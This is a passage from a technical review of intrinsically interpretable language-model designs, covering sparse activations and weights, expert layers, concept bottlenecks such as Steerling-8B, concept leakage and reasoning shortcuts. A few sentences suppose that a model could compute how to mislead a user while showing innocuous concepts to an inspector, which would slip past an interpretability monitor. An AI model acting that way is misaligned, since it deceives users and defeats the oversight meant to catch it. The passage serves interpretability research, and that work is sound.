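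| Tokens depend log-linearly on factors | Recovery through classification | Parallel differences between word pairs | Part–whole relations; circles and spirals in some layers | Plausible for common contrasts, doubtful in general |
| Few factors are active at once | Sparse dictionaries, SAEs | Most neurons seem to have one main job | Larger models need more neurons per token | Doubtful at the required level |
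| Training reaches the optimum | All of these results | Simple maps often relate separate models | Small gaps in loss can hide large internal differences | False |

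## Can sparse or modular structure be built in without labels?

Researchers who fit an SAE to a finished model assume that its hidden states are sums of a few fixed directions, and the SAE produces a dictionary even if that assumption is wrong. A developer can instead make the model itself sparse by constraining training so that it has to compute with a few units or connections at a time.

An identifiability theorem relies on assumptions about both the data and the model. The structural sparsity theorem, for example, requires few links between factors and words both in the learned model and in the process that produced the text. A training constraint can enforce this only in the model. If tone affects every word, a model with few links may learn readable variables, but they won't be the true factors.

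*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. It describes five design principles. Functional transparency builds a network from operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as curves people can plot. Concept alignment ties variables to human concepts, usually with labels. Representational decomposability puts different kinds of information in separate subspaces. Explicit modularisation divides the network into many modules and sends each input through only a few. Latent sparsity induction uses penalties or gates to keep most of an otherwise ordinary network inactive.

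### Limits on how many neurons are active

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried a soft limit called the softmax linear unit (SoLU). This activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(u)ᵢ = uᵢ × exp uᵢ / Σⱼ exp uⱼ.

If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, SoLU outputs 3.8 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron almost completely suppresses the weaker one. With SoLU, more neurons came to respond to a single recognisable concept. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that other features survived in the weakly active neurons, and that the next step, layer normalisation, could amplify them again. Suppose five of ten neurons have an input of 1 and the rest have 0. SoLU shrinks each 1 to 0.15. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same result as without SoLU.

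Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed a hard limit instead. In each MLP block of a five-layer model trained on children's stories, all but the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons output exactly zero. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from their strongest examples, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active in new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. However, the ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach that loss. The benefit may also be smaller in large models, since Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of ordinary neurons in a Qwen model were even more accurate on a similar but easier test.

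Each block's output is a sum of eight known vectors, which is the form that the sparse-recovery theorems assume. The active neurons are directly visible, so the code doesn't have to be recovered, and the model is useful for testing dictionaries fitted afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one block's outputs and gave it the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. Even with this information, the closest SAE direction to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709, so both methods missed much of the visible structure.

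They don't prove that another training run would learn the same neurons. Their experiments don't test this either, because all 35 models used the same random seed.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI mainly limited the connections between units. This discourages blending factors together, because blended factors take more connections to read. Suppose one neuron has to read tone and another truthfulness. If each factor has its own entry in the hidden state, two nonzero weights are enough. If the model rotates the factors by 45 degrees, both neurons must read both entries, which takes four. Ordinary training doesn't favor the first arrangement, but training with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights does.

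This resembles the argument for structural sparsity, but the links here are between parts of the model. Gao and colleagues support the idea with experiments rather than an identifiability proof.

After every update, the training procedure keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The procedure still computes gradients for all the weights, so a weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. It also keeps only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers and were trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models.

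Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it had to keep track of whether a variable was a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task alone. They trained a mask to switch individual nodes (neurons and channels) on or off, freezing each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. They trained the mask to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on its task.

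The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing lists estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that a circuit has been understood than its small size is.

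People named the units, and interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher roughly a day. The researchers had chosen the tasks for these circuits because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similarly low loss. The model had no reason to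 learn the nonsense task, so the pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that sparse training may not be.

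Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that sparse training does help, using a method that needs no pruning. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in a text the weight matters. A rule counted as reliable if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. They found reliable rules for 15.0% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Most of the weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short rule, and a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

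### How far does weight sparsity scale?

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, so they work less efficiently when zeros are scattered among the numbers. Better software could reduce this inefficiency, but the researchers do not expect networks with this kind of sparsity ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

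Adding more possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters was difficult. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still reported this limit when it appeared at ICML in 2026, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described further scaling as challenging in November 2026.

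One way to work around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In a preliminary test, changing the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the dense model predicted. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours such as deception. This would be post-hoc interpretability, however, because the dense model's training wouldn't change.

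### Experts with one job each

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides a layer into many small networks, or experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers mainly use this design to save computation, but it may also make neurons easier to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a single neuron inside an expert often detected a concept almost as well as a group of neurons could, whereas dense models usually needed the group. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) designs an MoE layer to have many neurons with few active at once.

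In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to provide enough experts for each to specialise in one concept. Their models have 262,144 experts per layer, each combining one of 512 half-experts with one of 512 others. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the router to use the experts evenly and choose among them confidently. The best version with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, slightly below the 52.0% of an ordinary model with 3.8 billion.

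The experts are not fully separate, because each half is shared by many of them. If one of the layer's routers combines halves 1 and 2 from the first set with halves 1 and 2 from the second, it activates all four combinations, even if only two are relevant. The experts' names can also be too narrow. An expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responded to SO₂, but also to "Formula F2", apparently a product name, in a passage about red algae. Only a few of the many units are active, as in sparse-recovery theorems. However, Park and colleagues demonstrate specialisation through examples and edits, and don't prove that the experts match true factors.

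In a standard MoE layer, the selected experts all write to every output entry, so their contributions overlap. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (MoWE; Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lets every expert read the whole input but gives each one its own output entry. The layer has 768 experts and selects 38 for each token. The paper scores readability by having a language model describe each entry from examples and test the description on new passages, with a correction for descriptions that also fit other entries.

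| Model | Language-model loss | Readability of output entries | Readability of SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 | not given |

MoWE's entries were slightly more readable than the features of an SAE fitted to the dense model. The standard MoE predicted text best but had the least readable entries. This is consistent with the finding about neurons inside experts, since adding the experts' outputs can blend what the neurons represent separately.

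Mankash and colleagues also tested MoWE against known factors, which is rarely done. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which produced both an observation and a target for the model to predict. MoWE, trained without labels for the causes, separated them more clearly internally than the dense model or the standard MoE did.

Any two experts write to different entries of the layer's output, so their effects on it are exactly perpendicular. Independent mechanism analysis assumes that the true factors' effects on data are perpendicular too. In MoWE this property holds by construction, but only between experts in the same layer. A single expert can still represent several concepts, and attention or later layers can mix the experts' outputs.

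### Training a model around a dictionary

hisku describes another option, which is to train an SAE together with the model and penalise hidden states that the SAE reconstructs badly. One way to write the loss is

L = L(next token) + β ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖²,

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state h, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by ‖h‖² stops the model from lowering the penalty just by shrinking h. hisku reports no experiment, and warns that a model might satisfy such a penalty without becoming meaningful to people. Also, if later layers still receive h, they can use whatever the SAE leaves out.

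Passing on only ĥ would close this gap, but doing so in a finished model can lower its performance. When Park and colleagues inserted SAEs into Gemma 2 2B, its average benchmark score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which activations the SAEs replaced.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes codebook features, a method that requires the model, during training, to express each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook. The loss covers both prediction and reconstruction. The method enforces the sparse form that dictionary theorems assume, but not their other conditions, such as the spark condition. The survey mentions no identifiability guarantee and notes that the tests used fairly small models and few tasks. People or another model would still have to name the codebook entries.

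Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise overlap between features. Their penalty, which applies to an SAE's dictionary and not directly to the language model, is the sum of the squared inner products between pairs of dictionary directions. They then freeze the dictionary, insert the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information passes through it, and fine-tune the model on mathematics problems. The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on a standard mathematics test. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" in a word problem with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly solved the same problem about "Aquaman". They report that stronger penalties made such edits more isolated.

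Their theorem limits how much editing one feature can disturb the output through other features. It assumes the hidden state is an exact sparse sum of the dictionary's directions. Under further assumptions about the features' activity, the bound is proportional to (d − 1)μ, where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared cosine between two of them. But 65,536 directions cannot all be perpendicular in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The smallest possible value of (d − 1)μ is about 27, and random directions give about 28, so the bound may be too loose to guarantee much.

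The theorem also doesn't establish identifiability, although nearly perpendicular directions help with it. By a classical result, a code with k active entries is the unique sparsest explanation if every pair of directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). Miller and colleagues use k = 20, so the limit is about 0.026. Any dictionary of this size must contain a pair with a cosine of at least 0.020, and a penalty on the total overlap doesn't ensure that every pair stays below the limit. The penalty also doesn't show what each feature represents, so the researchers had to find 12 features that they interpreted as first names before they could test edits.

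## Can named concepts be built in with labels?

Sparse and modular designs may produce readable variables, but someone still has to name them after training. Labels let people choose the names beforehand. Suppose an editor marks every paragraph of the toy corpus as warm or curt, and as mostly true or mostly false. A network that learns to predict the "warm" mark has a variable whose meaning the editor chose.

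Labels are the strongest kind of side variable, because they fix what a variable means as well as separating it from the others. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy. If a fraction p of the paragraphs with a given text carry the label and the network outputs q for that text, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The only minimum is at q = p, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output is the probability of the label given the text, with no order, scale or sign left unknown. The argument doesn't require independent factors, a restricted mixing function or the many conditions that the iVAE needs. However, training recovers the editor's concept, which may differ from the factor behind the text. For example, if the editor mistakes confidence for truth, the "true" variable will track confidence.

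### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. An encoder g turns the input x into predicted concepts ĉ, and a second network f, the head, predicts the answer y from ĉ alone. A person can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong, which changes the answer. There are three ways to train such a model:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the labels, and the head learns to predict answers from the true labels.
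- In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the head learns from the encoder's outputs.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising λ × (concept loss) + (answer loss), where λ sets the weight of the labels.

Joint training weakens the guarantee above, because the answers as well as the labels now shape the concept variables.

The design also assumes that the concepts are enough to determine the answer. This may hold for sorting birds by their markings, and earlier concept-bottleneck language models also used narrow lists of concepts for tasks such as sorting news articles. But a language model that represented only a text's tone and truthfulness couldn't name the capital of France. Generative models therefore add an unlabelled channel for everything the labels leave out, usually with a penalty for repeating what the named concepts already express.

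### Where do 33,732 labels come from?

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to use a far larger set of concepts. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from Guide Labs, which built it. No suitable set of labels existed, so the team first built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags describing their topic, purpose, style and so on.
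2. An algorithm grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. After discarding about 17,000 incoherent ones, a language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller network learned to assign the resulting concepts to new text, and labelled 11 billion passages with a total of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final library has 33,732 labels. Most of them are topics, and science alone accounts for 38%. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment.

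The labels are noisy. A language model rated how well the third-stage labels fitted new passages, on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central. The average was 2.94. The same model had written the original tags, although human raters who checked samples from the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher. Training on these labels builds any systematic errors in them into Steerling's named concepts.

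A language model can also invent a plausible name for an arbitrary cluster, so Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human raters. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these lists alone. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

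| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names were therefore at least as good as people's own. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate every concept, and the 34 tested are only about one in a thousand. The study tested only whether a name fits the labelled texts, not whether the variable in the trained model has that meaning.

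### Splitting each score into concepts

Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next token, but it scores tokens in the usual way, as h · w(y). The concept module comes just before this step. It writes the hidden state as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ is the named part, û the unlabelled part and ε the residual. The named part is a sum Σ kᵢKᵢ, in which kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 for how active concept i is, and Kᵢ is a learned direction. The unlabelled part has the same form, with 101,196 entries. Because the last step is linear, each token's score splits in the same way:

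ℓ(y) = k̂ · w(y) + û · w(y) + ε · w(y).

For example, if the "football" concept has an activation of 0.9 and Kᵢ · w("goal") is 2, football contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the score of "goal". Switching the concept off at this point, with everything else held fixed, lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

This exactness is weaker evidence than it may seem. The residual is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If someone shuffled the names or replaced the activations with random numbers, the contributions would still add up, and the model would still make the same predictions. An edit has an effect only because the editor leaves the residual as it was. The parts become meaningful only through training, which combines four losses:

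- The language loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept is active at one or more masked tokens, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 0.64.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled part to match what remains of h after subtracting the contributions of the correct named concepts.
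- The independence loss penalises correlations between the named and unlabelled parts.

Training also randomly drops part of the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily, and sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones (teacher forcing).

None of these losses fixes the meaning of individual unlabelled entries, because they depend only on the sum û. Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, reports in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) that some of these entries are easy to interpret, such as one that represents British spelling and another that represents the word "you" in six languages. But finding such meanings after training is still post-hoc interpretability.

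More importantly, the module explains only the last step. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the 32 layers below activated "football", and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it does. If the lower layers computed how to mislead a user and then activated innocuous concepts, the module's accounting of the scores would still be exact.

### How well does Steerling meet its own definition?

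The table compares Steerling with the five conditions in Madsen and colleagues' definition of inherent interpretability. Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. The developer chooses the thresholds ξ and ζ.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables help to compute the output | They lie on the path to the output, though the residual makes their sum independent of their values |
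| Agreement | The predicted effect of an edit is within ξ of the actual one | Exact for edits in the concept module |
| Validity | Training has covered such edits | Special training on injected concepts |
| Interpretation | The descriptions are accurate | Average rating of 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The variables explain at least a share ζ | 0.876, including unlabelled entries |

Validity needed the special training because Steerling at first responded poorly to edits in earlier layers. When Madsen and colleagues added a named concept's direction to those layers, about a third of concepts never became active in the module at any strength. They then trained the model on injected concepts. Over this whole later training stage, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Adebayo also reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80%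 to 29%. This is evidence that people can control the model, but suppression can work even if a concept's name describes it only partly.

A language model produced the interpretation score by comparing each concept's name with the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The low concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence of meaning than it appears. In the held-out test of Atlas, each passage received about eight of 33,732 possible labels, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

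Coverage uses absolute values:

(|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |residual|).

After the second of three training stages, average coverage was 0.876, which leaves 0.124 for the residual. Madsen and colleagues don't report separate shares for the named and unlabelled parts, so the named concepts could in principle contribute very little of the 0.876. Contributions can also cancel. If the named part adds 3 to a score, the unlabelled part subtracts 2 and the residual adds 1, coverage is 0.83, even though the residual is half of the final score.

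Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it made a smaller model less accurate. Removal raised coverage to 1 by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

### What does the concept module cost?

Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept module, to measure how much the module hurts performance. They found that it slightly changed how loss falls with computation, and that the performance penalty didn't grow with scale. Part of the apparent improvement with scale comes from the fixed size of the concept library. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, so small models are at an unusual disadvantage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the trend too steep.

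All four interpretability measures (concept loss, independence, coverage, and the match between names and tokens) also improved with computation. This is encouraging, since they could easily have worsened. However, the largest training run for the small concept models used only about 31 times as much computation as the smallest, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as that largest run. The table compares the predictions from the small models with Steerling's results.

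| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language loss | 2.61 | 2.72 | lower |
| Coverage | 0.915 | 0.876 | higher |
| Match between names and tokens | 3.87 | 3.77 | higher |
| Dependence between named and unlabelled parts | 2.16 | 1.55 | lower |

Most results were close to the predictions but slightly worse. Dependence was better than predicted until instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, raised it to 2.86.

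Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling beat two of them, but the best reached 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These comparisons don't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, because the other models used different data and training methods. Steerling's training also had flaws unrelated to interpretability. It masked too much text in the later stages and included too little mathematics and code, and further training recovered some of the lost ability. A second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept module would allow a much clearer comparison.

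### A variable that carries more than its name

Joint training can hide extra information in a concept variable without making its label less accurate. Suppose half the paragraphs in the toy corpus are warm, half are true, and warmth and truth are independent. Readers complain about any paragraph that is curt or false. A model must predict complaints using a single concept, "warm".

| Paragraph | True "warm" label | Model's "warm" activation | Complaint |
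|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Warm, mostly false | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Warm, mostly true | 1 | 0.95 | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, the variable identifies warm paragraphs perfectly. But the head can use a threshold of 0.8 to predict every complaint, because the activation also indicates whether a warm paragraph is true. If an editor sees 0.60 for a clearly warm paragraph and corrects it to 1, the model's correct prediction becomes wrong.

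Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage with information theory. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept's predicted value ĉᵢ or true value cᵢ reduces it. In the example, the true label removes 38% of the uncertainty about complaints and the activation removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures whether two concepts' predicted values are more informative about each other than their true labels are.

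A model can leak even when its accuracy is almost perfect. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D scenes, both of which predicted nearly every concept and answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was unaffected, but the other's accuracy fell 0.67 below that of a head trained on the true concepts. CTL is an informative but far from perfect predictor of this kind of loss. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.49, for images of skin lesions, to 0.84, and it was 0.72 for photographs of birds.

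They identified four main causes:

- **Weak supervision.** The concept loss has too little weight in training.
- **Too much room.** The variables can hold more than the labels require, as when a yes-or-no concept becomes a decimal number or a vector.
- **Missing concepts.** The labels don't contain everything needed for the answer. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **Too simple a head.** The head can't combine the concepts correctly, so the encoder does some of its work. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

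At least two of these causes seem relevant to Steerling. No list of concepts is complete for language, and Steerling turns yes-or-no labels into decimal activations. Its linear head may be a third cause. The unlabelled channel reduces the pressure to leak because it can carry information that the named concepts miss, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on such a channel so heavily that it bypasses the named concepts.

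The earlier example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender shows why the exact accounting doesn't help. The variable's activation might be higher in texts about men's sports, or its direction might raise the score of "he" as well as "goal". The module's figure for how much "sports" contributed to "he" would be correct, but an inspector would still not know that gender was involved.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the concepts are incomplete, a leaky model can give useful partial explanations and respond properly to corrections, provided it was trained to handle them. It also questions whether leaky models are less interpretable by any clear definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the answer can be useful if developers control it, but that information about one concept inside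 another is always undesirable.

For a doctor who checks each diagnosis, a partial explanation may well be better than none. A partial explanation is much less reassuring in safety monitoring, where the missing part may be what the monitor is supposed to find. Putting the extra information in a separate channel is a reasonable compromise, because inspectors can at least see how much of a prediction they don't understand.

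### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Labels for thousands of concepts are expensive, so developers may hope to replace them with a known rule linking concepts to answers. Suppose a model must learn the concepts "curt" and "false" without labels for either. Its training data only shows whether a reviewer flagged each paragraph, and the reviewer flags paragraphs that are curt or false but not both.

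| Paragraph | Intended concepts (curt, false) | Swapped concepts | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and true | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| Warm and false | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Curt and false | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |
| Warm and true | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |

A model that swaps the two concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut, because it gets every flag right even though its "false" variable detects curtness. Sixteen ways of assigning the concepts to the four kinds of paragraph produce the correct flags, and only one is intended.

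A second kind of answer could exclude the other 15. Suppose the publisher also issues a correction whenever a paragraph is false. Every combination of concepts now gives a different pair of answers, so a model that gets both answers right must have the right concepts. In general, a fixed rule excludes shortcuts if it gives different answers for different combinations and the training data contain every combination.

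*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. It proves that they can be excluded only if swapping two concepts never turns a valid assignment into another valid one. But this condition isn't always sufficient. For example, a model might name the season in which each of two texts is set, but be trained only on how many seasons later the second one is set. Swapping only winter and spring would make some of these differences wrong, but calling every season by the name of the next one would leave them all unchanged.

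The problem is harder when the model also learns the rule, as most concept bottlenecks do. The head can then compensate for a swap by using "curt" wherever it should use "false", so the names aren't determined even if every combination of concepts has a different answer. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for identifying both the concepts and the rule. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several natural remedies combined.

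Steerling has labels for all its named concepts, so the concepts can't simply swap names. But its concept loss is still symmetric across tokens, because the formula 1 − Π(1 − kₜ) gives the same result whichever token in a passage activates the concept. If a passage mentions football once, the loss is equally low whether "football" is active there or at an unrelated word. The labels therefore don't determine where the concept is active, though the language loss may favour the right place. Madsen and colleagues labelled individual tokens in a set of about 400 million tokens, but they used the labels to teach the model to respond to injected concepts, not to detect concepts in ordinary text.

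### Do the remedies work?

Researchers have measured the effects of several remedies, most of which have a cost or only partly solve the problem.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the parts independently and round concepts to 0 or 1 | Leakage scores close to zero | With concepts missing, the best accuracy of the head fell from about 1 to between 0.66 and 0.84 | Parisini and colleagues |
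| Give the concept loss more weight | Less leakage | Leakage never reached zero, and too much weight harmed training | Parisini and colleagues |
| Keep teacher forcing at 50% instead of phasing it out | Match between names and tokens of about 3.7 instead of 2.6 | Labels aren't available when people use the model | Madsen and colleagues |
| Penalise dependence between named and other parts | Dependence fell by 19% in the second training stage | Other changes happened at the same time, and dependence later rose | Madsen and colleagues |

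Representing each concept with a vector is a popular way to recover lost accuracy, but it makes leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors carried information about other concepts, and that stronger supervision increased this leakage. They also cite an earlier experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed the accuracy of a model that used such vectors. If a model's accuracy hardly depends on its named concepts, reading them can't reveal much about why it gave an answer.

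Steerling gives each concept one number and one fixed direction, which is more restrictive and therefore safer in this respect. But none of its four interpretability measures tests for leakage inside a named variable. The independence loss compares the named part as a whole with the unlabelled part and detects only linear relationships. Guide Labs could test for this leakage by applying the ICL score to its existing labels, which include references to demographic groups. This would show whether the "sports" variable contains more information about gender than the sports label does.

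## Would a recovered factor be one that people understand?

With labels, a developer can choose concepts that people already know. Without them, training may recover factors that people have no words for.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a ripe apple. Biological processes in the tree make the apple look ripe, but most people don't understand them. People do understand redness, but it isn't one of those causes. A method that recovered the true causes perfectly would therefore give most people variables they couldn't understand. Understanding also varies from person to person. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the term "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient.

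A familiar concept can also be a blend of several recovered factors. In the toy corpus, we might call a paragraph flattering if it is warm and mostly false. If training recovers tone and truthfulness separately, no single variable stands for flattery. An inspector can easily combine two factors, but when there are thousands, it may be hard to know which ones to combine.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that people may need new words for some recovered factors. It also argues that what people can discover depends on how they can interact with a model. Similarly, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so people need a magnet to tell them apart.

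### Matching a variable to a person's concept

Marconato, Passerini and Teso define when people can transfer the names of their own concepts to a machine's variables. Imagine that a person has a knob for each concept and watches the variables while turning the knobs. The definition has two conditions:

1. Each variable that is meant to be readable responds to only one concept. While that concept stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on the variable.
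2. As the concept increases, the variable on average always rises or always falls.

This is called alignment, a sense of the word unrelated to whether an AI system shares human goals. Aligned variables also can't leak information about other concepts.

Some identifiability theorems come close to guaranteeing this. If training recovers a continuous factor up to a stretching of its scale, the variable must always rise or always fall as the factor increases, because a continuous function that changed direction would give two factor values the same output. Time-contrastive learning can fail to meet this condition, since it may recover a factor's size but not its sign. But even the best theorems only relate the variables to the true factors, and alignment depends on how the variables relate to a person's concepts.

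A looser version of the definition allows variables within a group to be mixed. For example, a machine might store an object's position as a distance and a direction, while a person thinks in terms of left–right and up–down. This version would also suit a concept that needs two coordinates, such as a day of the week on a circle. However, people must be able to predict how a change in their concepts will affect the group. Marconato and colleagues suggest testing this with user studies.

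Translating a model's variables into concepts takes much less work when the variables are aligned with the concepts. For ten yes-or-no concepts, about ten interventions are enough if the variables are aligned, whereas working out the translation could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples if the model scrambles the concepts in a complicated way.

Even aligned variables can mislead someone who edits them. Suppose a model has accurate variables for the temperature and colour of a piece of metal, but no connection between them. Raising the temperature variable would leave the colour variable unchanged, although a person would expect hot metal to glow. To avoid misleading the person, edits to the model must have the same consequences as the corresponding changes to the person's concepts.

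### Why two minds might share a concept

The definition of alignment doesn't explain why a model trained without labels would learn human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a possible reason. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂. They may use different hidden variables, but each agent's variable must fully explain how the two parts depend on each other. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

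- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, Alice can be sure that it is a function of Bob's variable, whatever variable Bob uses. Each part of the data reveals Λ, so Λ is information that the parts share. Bob's variable explains everything the parts share, so it must contain Λ.

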